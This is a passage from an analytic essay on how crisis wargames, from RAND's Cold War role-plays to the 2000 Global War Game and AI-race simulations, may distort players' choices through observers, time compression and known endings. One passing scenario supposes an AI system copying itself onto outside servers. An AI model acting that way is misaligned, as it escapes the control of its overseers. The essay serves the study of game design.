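Games do have some real consequences, though, because players who hold back in front of their superiors are protecting their careers. If this inhibition is strong enough, the stakes in a game may be too low for the country and too high for the player.

Weuve and colleagues write that many high-level military games exclude foreign nationals partly because players tend to change their behavior in front of certain observers. They add that a wider audience can keep some issues from coming up at all, and they see no easy solution. Such omissions are especially hard to detect because they leave no suspicious move in the record. If a team of officials never discusses whether its own government would break an AI treaty, readers of the report may conclude that nobody thought of it.

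Senior people can also distort a game by playing in it. Downes-Martin (2012), in *Your boss, players and sponsor*, recalls a retired three-star officer who led a team and redesigned the game midway through. The game director lacked the skill and moral courage to stop him, and the change seriously damaged the results for the sponsor, a serving four-star officer. Rank evidently still matters during a game, and if even the director gives way, a junior player on the same team is unlikely to object to the senior player's plan.

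The story shows deference, which differs from caution because a junior player who defers to a bold superior will support a bold move. Downes-Martin also notes research showing that senior people tend to overestimate their influence over events they don't control. A group of generals or chief executives might therefore play recklessly even though all of them are worried about their reputations.

Which choices improve a player's reputation depends on the audience. An AI researcher among colleagues who worry about catastrophe may want to be seen halting the dangerous project, but at a more playful event, people may most admire the player who produces the best story. Lerner and Tetlock's finding about known audiences predicts that players will conform in both cases, so it predicts restraint only when the audience favors it.

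The usual remedy, a promise not to attribute remarks to individuals, frees players to say what they think but also removes one of the few real consequences of what they do. An official who knows that nobody outside the room will connect her with a decision may speak more honestly about her government's plans and also gamble more freely with its simulated army. An organizer has to decide whether guarded remarks or reckless moves would do more harm. Anonymity is probably justified in a game meant to bring up awkward possibilities, but the case is less clear in one meant to estimate how often leaders would take a dangerous risk.

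None of these practitioners counted how often the presence of observers changed a decision. Organizers could measure this by randomly choosing which sessions superiors may watch. There is good reason to believe that being watched inhibits players, but without such a test there is very little basis for estimating how much. An absorbing game may also make up for some of the missing stakes, as the restraint of RAND's Cold War players suggests.

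### From one chooser to a committee

Holt and Laury's participants chose alone, knew the exact probabilities and learned the result within minutes. None of this is true of a government deciding whether to shut down an AI system. Its members argue, depend on incomplete reports and have to guess how a rival will respond. They also risk other people's lives more than their own money, and they reached their posts through a long selection process that may have favored either bold or cautious people. The experiments can suggest the direction of an artifact in such a decision, but researchers cannot convert a difference of one or two safe lottery choices into a probability of war.

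Even if we knew how much a game changes each player's choices, the effect on the group would depend on how the group decides. Suppose five committee members decide independently, and each has a 60% chance of supporting a risky release in a game but only a 40% chance in reality. Under majority rule, the committee approves the release about 68% of the time in the game and 32% in reality, so the individual gap of 20 percentage points grows to about 37 for the group. If the release needs all five votes, the committee approves it about 8% of the time in the game and 1% in reality, and the gap shrinks to about seven points.

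Real committee members influence one another, so these numbers are only an illustration. But they show why an AI game could exaggerate recklessness much more if one player or a quick majority makes the decision than if a single worried adviser can block the release.

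## RAND's Cold War crisis games and the restraint of their players

Players used nuclear weapons freely in one early Cold War crisis game at RAND. But in the role-plays that RAND developed soon afterwards, and in most of those that senior American officials played up to the early 1970s, players were very careful, even though no lives were at stake. These role-plays are the strongest evidence against Rubel's claim that play makes people too aggressive.

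### Two games called COW

In the mid-1950s, two RAND divisions each built a "Cold War Game", and both shortened the name to COW. Emery (2021) reconstructs the two games from RAND's archives in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*.

The mathematicians built their game first, hoping to develop it into a way to test real strategies. The players jointly managed 19 countries with simple economies of five commodities. They could trade, form alliances, sabotage one another and fight with conventional or atomic weapons. Everyone could see everyone else's board. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, compared a player to an "analogue computer" that takes in stimuli and produces strategic decisions. In one round, the United States and the Soviet Union dropped hydrogen bombs early on, and a third player, who ran a "synthetic Middle East", then occupied both countries. The final round covered about two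 years and ended in atomic war.

RAND's social scientists thought this design was ridiculous. They created a role-playing game instead and ran it four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Regional specialists played the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe. They could attempt anything the referees considered feasible, and they submitted their moves in secret, though the referees might leak them. A group called the Committee on Nature added events that no government controls, such as famines and the deaths of important people. In the last round, 13 people from RAND and the State Department worked on the game almost full-time for a month.

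Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the four rounds. W.P. Davison of RAND recalled that players felt a "sense of crushing responsibility", which sometimes made the game exhausting. Players who had called for bold policies in print or in the classroom usually became as cautious as the leaders they had criticized.

Davison's observation compares the same people in two situations where they had little to lose, since neither writing an article in favor of boldness nor playing a game starts a war. The players were more careful in the game, where they had to choose a particular move and wait for an opponent's answer, so something other than real stakes can evidently produce caution.

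### Realism or the rules

Emery attributes the players' restraint to realism, which he says engaged their emotions, and with them their ethical intuitions, even though they hardly ever used moral language. The mathematicians' game, by contrast, reduced a hydrogen bomb to a table of percentages. The comparison is a weak test of realism because the games also differed in their players, rules and purposes, though Emery calls it a strong test because both took place at the same institution at about the same time. He says it is "not certain" why the mathematicians used nuclear weapons so readily, and mentions that they may have lacked commitment or been deliberately pushing the boundaries.

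A simpler reason may be that the players who bombed early saw that the rules favored striking first, much as Frank's losing cadets worked out where they could still score points. According to the mathematicians' table, an attacker that had not yet been hit that year destroyed 50% of a fresh target's capital, 30% of its population and 30% of its forces. Otherwise the losses were 30%, 15% and 15%. A third level, with heavier losses, applied in all cases. If the first two levels mean what they seem to, a country that struck first did roughly twice the damage of one that retaliated, so anyone who expected a war had a good reason to start it.

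The only political scientist among the players also complained that the game "did not allow for any real political action". Helmer disagreed, pointing to all the bribes, threats and alliances. But if the complaint was fair, the players had few interesting alternatives to bombing.

In the social scientists' game, the referees could reject a move that didn't fit a country's history or the legal limits on its leaders. A player who wanted to open with hydrogen bombs would have had to convince them that a real government could do it. Some of the restraint may therefore have come from the referees' rulings, or from players not proposing moves they expected the referees to reject.

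The instructions also affected how the teams played, because every team except the American one had to do what it thought its government would do. A careful Soviet move was therefore a prediction of what Moscow would do, which a specialist could make without feeling any responsibility. In one round the Soviet team modernized its forces while pursuing a "peaceful" foreign policy, which gave the Americans little reason even to consider a nuclear strike.

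Emery is probably right that the role-play felt more serious, but it is much less clear that this feeling, rather than the referees or the instructions, kept the players from using nuclear weapons. RAND recorded the mathematicians' two-week game in full, and the recordings might help answer this, but Emery found no machine at RAND that could play them.

### Three European crises

Later games at RAND kept the role-play and detailed scenarios, but their players escalated. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) describes three games about crises in Europe in the late 1960s. A Blue team played the United States, a Red team played the Soviet Union, and control played everyone else. The first game took two afternoons and the second five mornings. The third lasted two weeks, with the teams meeting on alternate mornings and Blue's political leaders separated from its military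 advisers.

All three followed much the same course. Blue began with small steps, hoping to show resolve while leaving Red room to back down. Red responded with similar steps. Blue then decided small steps were useless and sharply escalated the violence, without further testing what Red wanted. Red would have settled for minor political gains, but by matching Blue's moves it took risks far out of proportion to those gains.

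Averch and Lavin attribute much of this to the format. Real governments are always in contact through ambassadors and go-betweens, but the players could send only formal notes and "hot-line" messages, which control screened. Waiting, or sending a note without a military move, tended to look like weakness. Control also had to play all the allies and neutrals while knowing both sides' plans, so it usually described them as silent or wavering. When Red heard in the third game that an important country was wavering, Red told control it was willing to accept Blue's terms. Control then manipulated that country's behavior to keep the game going.

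The staff had removed a peaceful way out, so any escalation that followed was at least partly a game artifact. It is poor evidence of a behavioral artifact, though, because real leaders with such bad communications might have escalated too. A follow-up paper, *Dilemmas in the Politico-Military Conduct of Escalating Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1965), also found inconsistencies between political leaders' decisions and the actions that followed, because political and military players had different responsibilities and saw the crisis differently. As a result, a game can apparently escalate further than its president intended.

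Averch and Lavin call it "moot" whether a real crisis would be milder than their games. Both superpowers had so much prestige at stake in Europe that a real crisis there might escalate just as far. They thought it might escalate much more slowly, because diplomats would have more options at each level of violence. They also judged that tit-for-tat was more common in their games than in history. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, the Soviet Union did not respond to American pressure by putting pressure on Berlin.

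The speed of escalation in these games was probably an artifact, but the level it reached may not have been. An AI game that fits two years of diplomacy into three hours very likely distorts the speed of escalation too. Averch and Lavin warn against blaming the format for every bad decision, since real leaders under pressure also fixate on one issue and refuse to examine alternatives.

### Substitute people

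William Jones, who designed the procedures for these three games, soon defended crisis gaming against Robert Levine, a colleague who had taken part in the series. In 1964 the two men and the economist Thomas Schelling circulated drafts through RAND's internal mail. Levine republished the exchange in 1991 because he felt the issues were still relevant, according to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007).

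In the reissue, *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991), Levine's most relevant objection is that games use "ersatz people". The players do not share the characteristics of the leaders they simulate, so their choices are a poor basis even for hypotheses about those leaders. He also objects to "ersatz history", meaning scenarios far removed from present events. He worries that a scenario will come to seem probable just because people have played it. If he is right, a more absorbing game is also more misleading. He also worries that readers will mistake a game's result for a confirmed conclusion about policy.

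Jones replied that a designer could start with current newspapers and add future equipment, because many disputes last for years. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of ersatz history, but it doesn't address the problem of the people involved.

Schelling defended games because two separate teams, neither knowing what the other is planning, can misread each other, bluff or reach an accommodation, which a single analyst can't reproduce alone. He compared this to a picture with a hidden face. The person who drew it can't judge how hard the face is to see, and has to show the picture to somebody else. Similarly, a strategist who thinks a warning is obvious can use a game to find out whether another team understands it.

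This defense holds when games are used to find possibilities. If one RAND team misreads a warning, that warning can be misread, whoever the players are. But it does not answer Levine's objection when games are used to estimate how likely a Soviet leader was to misread the warning, or what he would have done next. Much of the disagreement disappears once these two uses are separated. A single AI game can reveal an unexpected way for a race to start, even with ersatz people, but it can't show how often real executives would join in.

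### Two nuclear games in 26

The obvious alternative to stand-in players is real officials. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button* (Pauly, 2018) examines records of American political-military games from 1958 to 1972, many of which grew out of the social scientists' role-play. The players included diplomats, military officers and civilian nuclear strategists. According to Emery, they used nuclear weapons in only two of the 26 games, when American troops faced serious defeat, and the participants regretted it.

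Pauly looked for the reasons players gave for their restraint. According to Ludvik's review of the study (*Article Review 120*, 2019), players cited fear of retaliation in 12 games, saw no practical use for nuclear weapons in nine, and worried about reputation in eight. They made ethical arguments in only three games and raised concerns about setting a precedent in one.

Emery thinks players kept their moral feelings to themselves because strategists considered moral talk irrational and unprofessional. If so, his account is hard to test, because players with no moral objection would have been just as silent. Fear of retaliation and doubts about the military usefulness of nuclear weapons are enough to explain much of the players' restraint.

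Pauly addresses the worry that games are artificial. He argues that these games validly simulated how leaders and advisers would debate the use of nuclear weapons, because senior people took part and explained their decisions afterwards. He also quotes John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had played in games Schelling designed, as saying during the Cuban missile crisis that "this crisis sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". Ludvik accepts that the games were realistic enough to support some conclusions, but notes that players knew their decisions had no real consequences.

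McNaughton's remark is good evidence that the games captured the atmosphere and arguments of a crisis, but not that he would have made the same choices in a game and a real crisis. People can recognize a situation and still be more frightened when it is real. A better reason to trust the result is that no real leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, despite several serious crises. Nuclear use in two of the 26 games may even suggest that players were slightly bolder than real leaders, although designers also tend to write scenarios that are harsher than real crises.

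Ludvik mainly objects that some scenarios may not have tempted anyone to use nuclear weapons. One is listed simply as a "Poland crisis", and NATO had not used nuclear weapons when Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956. But in a game called DETEX, the designers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and as safe to use as possible, and the American team still could not see how the weapons would deter further attack. Ludvik also finds about a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions debatable, which makes the ranking of reasons less certain but does not affect the count of nuclear strikes.

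### Experts, students and foreign officers

Pauly also found that these elite players were much more cautious than undergraduates in similar games at Stanford in the 1960s. If experience makes people careful, games with inexperienced players would exaggerate recklessness.

Other evidence conflicts with this. In *Political Gaming and Foreign Policy Making during Crises*, Mandel (1977) drew on games at RAND and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), two CIA games that he directed, and a series he ran with students at Yale. The Yale games copied one of the CIA games, about islands that China and Vietnam both claimed. Expert and non-expert students produced similar results, which also resembled those of the RAND and MIT games. Mandel concluded that professional players may not always be necessary.

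He also argued that political gaming improves decision making during crises. He reasoned that officials decide badly partly because of the organizations they work in, but that their distorted images of an enemy are deep beliefs they bring into a game. If he is right, officials in a game may debate more openly than they would in a real crisis but remain just as suspicious of the other side. Because his data come from games, they can't show whether the same people would have decided differently in a real crisis.

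Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming program at the Hoover Institution, says in a Hoover interview that nearly all Americans open a game the same way, whether they are undergraduates or senior practitioners. They gather intelligence, try some covert operations and play for time. Some of her foreign players are more aggressive on the first move. When her group ran the same game with NATO players and in South America, the South American officers were more likely to attack the enemy's nuclear forces early. Schneider suggests this is because they had not spent 50 years hearing about nuclear stability, as NATO officers had.

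All these players had equally little at stake, but some were more aggressive than others, so low stakes don't produce one fixed level of recklessness. In another game, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer had 580 players face a nuclear crisis in which cyberattacks might disable their weapons. They found that fear of such attacks created no immediate incentive for preemptive nuclear use, and that overconfidence was the greater danger.

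### Officials who played Vietnam first

The Pentagon's Sigma games come unusually close to the best comparison, which would follow the same people from a game into the real decision. In 1964, a working group met every day for two weeks to recommend policy on Vietnam to a simulated cabinet. The senior players included Air Force chief of staff Curtis LeMay, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and CIA director John McCone.

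In both games that year, the players escalated tit for tat, with each move slightly stronger than the last. Control ruled that this did little to defeat the Viet Cong, and the games indicated that a war would be long and expensive. According to Schneider, the officials ignored these results and advocated the same policies in reality, and those policies failed.

The officials' choices in the game do seem to have matched the ones they favored in life. This is rare and valuable evidence that officials can play as they would act. But the match may have come easily, because they were already arguing about Vietnam at work and could have used the game to promote policies they had settled on. The games also don't seem to have changed their minds, whereas Davison reported that RAND's players judged foreign policy differently after playing.

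### A story in place of stakes

In *Why Wargaming Works* (2011), Peter Perla, who also worked on *Wargame Pathologies*, and ED McGrady suggest why an imaginary decision can feel heavy. They compare a wargame to fiction, which can move people who know that the events are invented. A player is more deeply involved than a reader because the player makes the decisions that shape the story and then has to deal with the results. Perla and McGrady argue that people take in such an experience much as they would a real one, for good or ill. A good story could therefore give decisions some of the weight that real stakes would.

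Emery cites a survey of 77 participants in MIT's games in which about 65% described their emotional involvement as "extreme" or "intense". Lincoln Bloomfield, who ran the games, said that leaving one was like waking from a vivid dream. Rautenbach writes in *Play to prevent* that scholars have found that people in wargames act more like their real counterparts, which makes the data more realistic. Strong feelings alone cannot establish this, because people can be frightened by a story they know is fictional.

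Involvement doesn't reliably lead to restraint either. *Nuclear War Games* (2024), a blog post, relates the journalist William Langewiesche's account of a 1983 game that included Caspar Weinberger, the US secretary of defense. After a Soviet chemical and biological attack in Germany, NATO responded with small nuclear weapons meant to control escalation. The Soviet side escalated slightly, NATO replied, and the war went out of control, even though the players had "bought in" and meant well. Well-meaning leaders might lose control of a real war too, so the game is compatible with Perla and McGrady's theory. It is harder to reconcile with Emery's view that feeling the weight of a decision encourages restraint.

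An experiment could at least test whether involvement changes players' choices. Researchers could draw players from one pool, give them the same rules and randomly assign them to a vivid or a bare version of the same crisis. That would remove most of the differences that spoil the comparison between RAND's two games. If players with the vivid version used fewer nuclear weapons, the added detail would have made them more cautious, though perhaps more cautious than a real president would be.

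To learn whether the story makes choices more realistic, researchers would need to compare players' moves with decisions they later make for real. Officials could play out a trade dispute or a flood a few months before they expect to handle one, then rate how absorbed they were in the game. If the most absorbed players' moves best predicted what they later did, that would be good evidence for Perla and McGrady's view. Playing might also influence the later decision, so a comparison group of officials would have to make it without having played. These decisions are far less serious than nuclear war, but they matter much more to the people making them than Holt and Laury's lotteries did.

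### When restraint is the artifact

As the previous section described, observers can inhibit play. A player who orders a nuclear strike over Berlin, killing millions of people in the scenario, is likely to look bad to colleagues she will have to keep working with. The players Pauly studied worried about their reputation with the world, the public, allies and "peers". The president in the scenario would have cared about most of these, but the worry about peers might also have been the player's own. A transcript may not show whose worry it was.

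Emery suggests that the RAND players also held back because they worried that escalation in the game might encourage escalation in the real world. That is a sensible worry for a defense expert whose report may reach the Air Force, but it has nothing to do with what a real president would do in the crisis.

Players may also have held back because a nuclear war would spoil the game. Thirteen people who have set aside a month for a role-play would probably resent a player who started a nuclear war in the first week. The social scientists' rules did let the referees return to an earlier date and try a different sequence of moves, so a strike need not have ended the game. The mathematicians' game still offers some support for this explanation, because play there went on after the hydrogen bombs fell, and the third player profited from them.

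Players also don't always retreat, even though they lose nothing real by doing so. In Averch and Lavin's games, Blue repeatedly used more force rather than accept small losses, because it thought those losses would shift the balance of power in Europe. The presence of colleagues and a stenographer didn't inhibit everyone, either. Schneider quotes LeMay's line about bombing Vietnam "back into the Stone Age" from the Sigma records.

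Most of the nuclear restraint was probably not an artifact of the games. The reason players gave most often was fear of retaliation, which a real leader would have felt more strongly. Real leaders have also refrained from nuclear strikes since 1945. Some of the players' restraint may still have come from the format. Organizers could measure how much by having players vote on a strike by secret ballot, or by announcing at the start that play will continue after a nuclear exchange. If more players then chose to strike, embarrassment or the wish to keep playing had been holding them back.

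The same doubt applies to caution about AI. Schneider's group has run a game with about 300 participants about AI-enabled weapons in a crisis between the United States and China. She says that people generally don't trust the AI and prefer some human control, even when this makes them less effective. Players who make that choice give up only simulated effectiveness, but a real commander might lose ships or soldiers. The group also ran the game with large language models, which mostly chose some human control as well. The models had no colleagues to impress, but they were trained on what people write, so their choices may only repeat what people say they would do.

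## The 2000 Global War Game: short turns and a known last move

Averch and Lavin suspected that their format made crises escalate too fast. In August 2000, the US Naval War College ran a game about speed. The college had held its Global War Game every year since the late 1970s, and this time about 600 invited players and guests met for two weeks to explore network-centric warfare. This is the idea that forces sharing everything they see over a computer network can act so quickly that an enemy never catches up.

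*Global 2000* (Watman, 2001) describes a scenario set in 2010, in which a technologically advanced power called Red planned a surprise attack on its neighbor Brown. Brown was an ally of Blue, which stood for the United States and its coalition. Red meant to hide its preparations behind an annual military exercise. It attacked Blue's sensor network early, but the sensors still tracked Red's troops as they massed. Before Red attacked Brown, Blue's political leaders decided they had "unambiguous warning" and approved large-scale strikes. Red still seized part of Brown and hit Blue's ships and aircraft, but it never recovered. The controllers stopped play when Red was about to lose its last footholds.

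According to Rubel, who watched the game, the approval came so quickly because control had a small cell of experts play the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed this cell to decide fast. The cell's quick, aggressive decisions let the military commanders strike preemptively and win what he calls a smashing victory. The verdict after the game was that networks had made command faster and that this was a very good thing. Rubel considers the verdict invalid because the leadership above the commanders was so unrealistic.

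His criticism of the cell is one observer's opinion, published six years later. But Watman, who chaired the department that ran the game, concedes most of the facts. He writes that the designers deliberately removed almost all political constraints, and that a more realistic leadership cell would have slowed events down. The controllers also let Blue behave much more aggressively than it would have in reality. He defends this as a necessary "laboratory condition" for seeing what networked forces could do. Rubel gives a more general reason for this choice, which is that players who are free to act as political leaders tend to disrupt the military operations the game is supposed to examine.

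The choice was reasonable for some purposes. Within an hour of the start, players had put so many files on the network that it slowed down. They could also edit and repost one another's messages, so commanders' orders soon circulated in several versions and nobody knew which was authoritative. Officers would probably have had these problems under any president. Weuve and colleagues call a game "healthy" if it meets its objectives, and by that standard Global 2000 may have been fairly healthy as a trial of the network.

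The game does not justify praising speed, because it had no way to show the harm that acting quickly can do. Red was about to attack, although it had held the same exercise without incident in the two previous fictional years. A fair test would include a version in which the third exercise was also harmless, so that a fast Blue would start a war by mistake.

Watman suspects that the pressure to strike early was real rather than a game artifact. Information about an enemy goes out of date, and Blue could see that some of Red's troops would soon disperse and become harder to hit. Even with the constraints relaxed, the commanders and the simulated political leaders disagreed about how soon to act. Watman is probably right, but a real president would also have heard from allies, who, he notes, typically demand restraint as a condition of taking part. The game is decent evidence that good sensors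 tempt commanders to strike early, but it provides very little evidence about whether a government would let them.

Some of the cell's boldness may also have come from who played the roles. A newsletter of the U.S. Army War College (2000) reports that the college's staff filled posts throughout the game, including umpires and role players for the national leadership. People who teach military strategy may approve a strike more readily than a politician would, even without pressure from the directors.

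### What a short turn leaves out

Global 2000 saved time by leaving out people whose participation would have taken time. Most crisis games compress time instead. If a game covers two years in four hours, each minute of play represents about three days. When the players argue for five minutes about whether to shut down an AI lab, about two weeks pass in the scenario, but nobody has had more than five minutes to think.

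In a real government, officials would use those two weeks to consult other agencies and perhaps allies. Someone would draft the order and discover that it didn't say who should carry it out. Lawyers would ask what authority the president had to issue it. The president might change his mind, or a new report might arrive. In a game, the order usually takes effect once the player has announced it and control has ruled that it is possible.

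Several weak checks can together stop many rash orders. If consultation, drafting, legal review and second thoughts each had an independent 10% chance of stopping a rash order, together they would stop about 34% of them. A game without these steps would let all the rash orders through. The numbers are invented, but a simulated government can look reckless for this reason even if its leader is no bolder than the real one.

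But the same steps also delay sensible orders. A simulated president can shut down a dangerous AI system in five minutes, which a real president might not manage in a month. Compression removes obstacles to whatever the players want to do first, so they look too reckless if they want to race and too competent if they want to stop.

Short turns also merge many small choices into one large one. Over three months, a company might offer a new model to 100 testers, then to 10,000 customers and then to everyone, checking for problems at each stage and withdrawing the model if necessary. In a game with three-month turns, the player says she is releasing the model, and control announces what happened. She has no chance to notice an early problem and stop, so she may look more reckless than a real executive with the same attitude to risk.

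Merging choices can also have the opposite effect. People sometimes get into danger through a series of steps that each seem too small to worry about. A player who has to approve all the steps at once may see the danger and refuse, while a real executive would have agreed to each in turn.

A short turn hides more caution when the real decision would take longer. Launching a national crash program involves budgets, contracts and hearings, so a five-minute decision leaves out much of the resistance the program might meet. But if an AI system is copying itself onto outside servers, officials may have to act within the hour, so a half-hour turn gives players about as much time as they would really have.

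In that case, the players lack the strain of a real crisis. Rubel quotes Admiral Arleigh Burke as saying that nobody can duplicate "the strain that a commander is under" when deciding in combat. Players are usually rested and expect to go home that evening, while real officials may have been awake for two days, with alarming rumors arriving constantly and their families in danger. A tired leader might lash out at a rival or put off an urgent decision, so rested players could seem either more cautious or more decisive than real leaders would be.

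### Why a known last turn matters

Compression also limits a session to a few turns, and players often know which one will be the last. An end-of-game effect is a change in behavior near a known last move, when no later consequences remain. Frank's recordings could not show whether the approaching end caused gamer mode, but economists can study endings in isolation with a much simpler game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

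Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In an AI race, cooperating might mean keeping an agreement to test models before release, and defecting might mean secretly breaking it. There are four possible payoffs:

- T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates.
- R, the reward, goes to each player when both cooperate.
- P, the punishment, goes to each player when both defect.
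- S, the "sucker's payoff", goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. If the players meet only once, each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Yet both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

Meeting repeatedly makes threats possible. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then retaliates by defecting for the rest of the game. Let δ be the chance that there will be another turn. A player who always cooperates can expect R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets T once and P on every later turn, for an expected total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

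δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5, so cooperation can last if there is at least a 50% chance of another turn. If the chance is 80%, a player expects 3/0.2 = 15 points from cooperating and 5 + 4 = 9 from defecting, so the threat of retaliation is strong enough to deter defection. Such a game lasts 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 turns on average.

Now suppose the players know that there will be exactly five turns. Nobody can retaliate after turn five, so both defect on that turn. Both expect this on turn four, and nothing they do then can change it, so they defect on turn four as well. The same reasoning applies to turn three and so on back to turn one. Game theorists call this backward induction. Because they know when the game will end, two perfectly calculating players would earn 5 points each instead of the 15 they could have earned by cooperating throughout.

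Brightman and Dewey (2014), in *Trends in Modern War Gaming*, warn against confusing game theory with war gaming. They worry mainly that analysts turn complicated human motives into numbers and then trust the numbers too much. The warning is fair here because a dozen people playing governments and companies don't share a table of payoffs, and they can talk, bargain and change the subject. A game-theory formula can suggest why a known ending might encourage betrayal, but it can't predict how many players will betray anyone.

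### Fixed and random endings in the laboratory

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) directly compared games with known and unknown endings. He had 390 undergraduates in Los Angeles play prisoner's dilemmas for money, earning about $19 on average. In some sessions, a participant rolled a four-sided die after every round to decide whether the game continued. In others, everyone knew the exact number of rounds. He matched the average lengths, so a game with a three-in-four chance of continuing could be compared with one of exactly four rounds. Participants played several games, each against a new partner.

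The table shows the percentage of choices that were cooperative, leaving out each group's first three games, when people were still learning.

| Round | Exactly four rounds | Three-in-four chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 46% |
| 2 | 22% | 41% |
| 3 | 19% | 39% |
| 4 | 11% | 35% |

When people knew the fourth round was the last, they cooperated about as rarely as strangers who met only once, around 10% of the time. When it might not be the last, they cooperated more than three times as often. The difference was smaller in the first round but already present, which suggests that some players were thinking ahead to the end.

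Dal Bó's experiment also tested the formula, using two sets of payoffs. The first set (T = 100, R = 65, P = 35) requires a 54% chance of continuing, and the second (T = 100, R = 75, P = 45) requires only 45%. When the actual chance was 50%, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set and in 19% with the second. In single-round games, the second set produced no more mutual cooperation than the first, so the higher reward alone does not explain the difference.

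Meeting the condition is far from enough to make players cooperate, however. Even with the better payoffs and a 75% chance of continuing, both players cooperated in only about a quarter of rounds. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) gave each participant between 23 and 77 games with random endings. Cooperation dwindled with experience when the condition failed, and experienced players often still failed to cooperate when it held. A designer who hides the ending should therefore not expect players to become trusting.

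Known endings also damage cooperation less than backward induction implies. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) reanalyzed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one. In the new experiment, students played up to 30 games of either four or eight rounds, with a randomly chosen partner for each game. The payoffs made cooperation fairly attractive in some games and riskier in others.

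With eight rounds and the more attractive payoffs, almost 90% of players cooperated in the first round by the end of the session, although strict backward induction predicts that nobody would. Most had learned to cooperate up to some round and then defect. As players gained experience, cooperation in the eight-round games broke down earlier, after four or five rounds instead of about six. Embrey and colleagues found the same slow shift toward earlier defection in the older experiments once players had settled on this kind of strategy. One possible explanation they describe, from economic theory, is that a player who thinks the other might be a genuine reciprocator has a reason to cooperate until the end is near.

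Most people play a given AI crisis game only once, so they resemble these students in their first few games. In a session of eight turns, an end-of-game effect should show up mainly in the last two or three. If players start racing on turn one, the known ending is probably not the main reason. It is probably not the main reason for the large-scale strikes in Global 2000 either, because Blue's leaders approved them with Red's invasion and a counteroffensive still to come. The lack of an aftermath may still have made the strikes easier to approve, because the leadership cell never had to negotiate a peace or explain to its allies why it had not waited for the invasion.

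A known last move affects very short games more. With four rounds, only about a third of Dal Bó's players cooperated even at the start. Longer turns make the problem worse because fewer fit into the same fictional period. Two years make eight turns of three months but only four of six months. A designer who lengthens the turns to finish the game sooner may leave too few for retaliation to matter.

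Adding turns moves the ending further away, but it also gives players more rounds in which to benefit from cooperating. Embrey and colleagues compared eight-round games with unattractive payoffs and four-round games with attractive ones, choosing the payoffs so that the balance between the value and the risk of cooperating was similar. First-round cooperation was also similar, mostly between 40% and 60%. The number of turns apparently mattered mainly because it changed the value of cooperating. In an AI game, players will have little reason to keep a treaty for eight turns if it brings them nothing until the last one.

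### Hiding the ending

The obvious remedy is to stop telling players when the game will end. After each turn, Control could roll dice to continue the game with a probability of 80%. With the payoffs in the example, cooperation would then be worthwhile on every turn, because players would never know they were on the last one.

This can be awkward in practice, because one session in five would end after a single turn and about one in six would last more than eight turns, which is more than four hours if each turn takes half an hour. Organizers could promise a minimum of three turns and start rolling only after the third, which would give seven turns on average. Dal Bó describes an earlier public-goods experiment that worked in much the same way, with at least 20 rounds before the random ending began.

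Players also know that a session has to end at some point. Dal Bó acknowledges that his participants must have understood this, but argues that changing the odds of another round would still change how much future play they expected. His games took seconds per round, so an hour-long session left plenty of time for more. In a crisis game with half-hour turns, players can guess from the clock that one turn is left. To hide the ending properly, organizers would have to reserve much more time than they expected to use and be willing to finish early.

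Alternatively, they could announce the last turn but play out some of what follows. For example, players might learn at the start that they will have to defend their decisions at a simulated inquiry, or that the next group will inherit the world they leave behind. Players would then have a future to consider, even on a predictable schedule. The effect would depend on whether they cared about the inquiry or the next group, and a player who was enjoying the game might not mind leaving the next group a disaster.

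### When the race itself has a last move

Hiding the ending from players could also make a game less realistic. Some people expect a race to build powerful AI to end with one side so far ahead that nobody can ever retaliate against it. If they are right, a government that breaks a treaty just before that point is responding to its situation, and a player who does the same on the last turn may be portraying that government accurately. A game that stops when transformative AI arrives, as the early CSER role-play did, would then reproduce this feature of the race.

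This is a strong objection, and it holds even if nobody knows the exact date. Suppose leaders think each turn has a 60% chance of being the last on which retaliation is possible. The chance of continuing is then 40%, below the 50% needed for cooperation in the example. Cooperation is worth 3/0.6 = 5 points and defection about 5.7, so defecting is the better choice from the first turn. If the real race is like this, players who break agreements early are not necessarily being careless or playing to win.

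But a decisive lead may be less final than it looks in a game. The losing country would still have nuclear weapons, spies and perhaps a stolen copy of the model, and the winners would have to live with whatever they had built. If rushing makes a loss of control likely, the "temptation" payoff could be lower than the reward for cooperating, and the situation would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. Racing may also bring the last move closer, so the players partly determine how long the game lasts, which the simple formula leaves out.

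To find out which ending players react to, a designer could separate the end of the session from the end of the race. Every group would know that the session lasts six turns. In a random half of the groups, decisive AI would become possible on turn three, and play would continue afterwards. In the other half, it would become possible on turn six. If players in both halves mostly broke their agreements on turns five and six, the known end of the session would be the likely cause. If players in the first half instead broke them just before turn three, they would be reacting to the race.

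The designer could also keep the AI timetable fixed and hide only the end of the session. Late betrayals that disappeared would probably have been artifacts of the known ending, while any that remained would need another explanation. However, control also has to decide what a decisive lead allows the winner to do, and betrayal is more tempting if control rules that the losers cannot recover. Ideally, the designer would write these rules before play and try at least two versions.

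A clean test of compression would instead keep the scenario and the number of turns the same but give some groups ten minutes per turn and others 40. Dividing the same two years into more turns would also give players more chances to retaliate and more time to benefit from cooperation. A third set of groups could have 40 minutes and a rule that major orders must go through a player acting as the government's lawyer. If the extra time changed little but the lawyer stopped many rash orders, then the main thing the short turns had hidden was other people's caution.

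## Players who work out what the designer has planned

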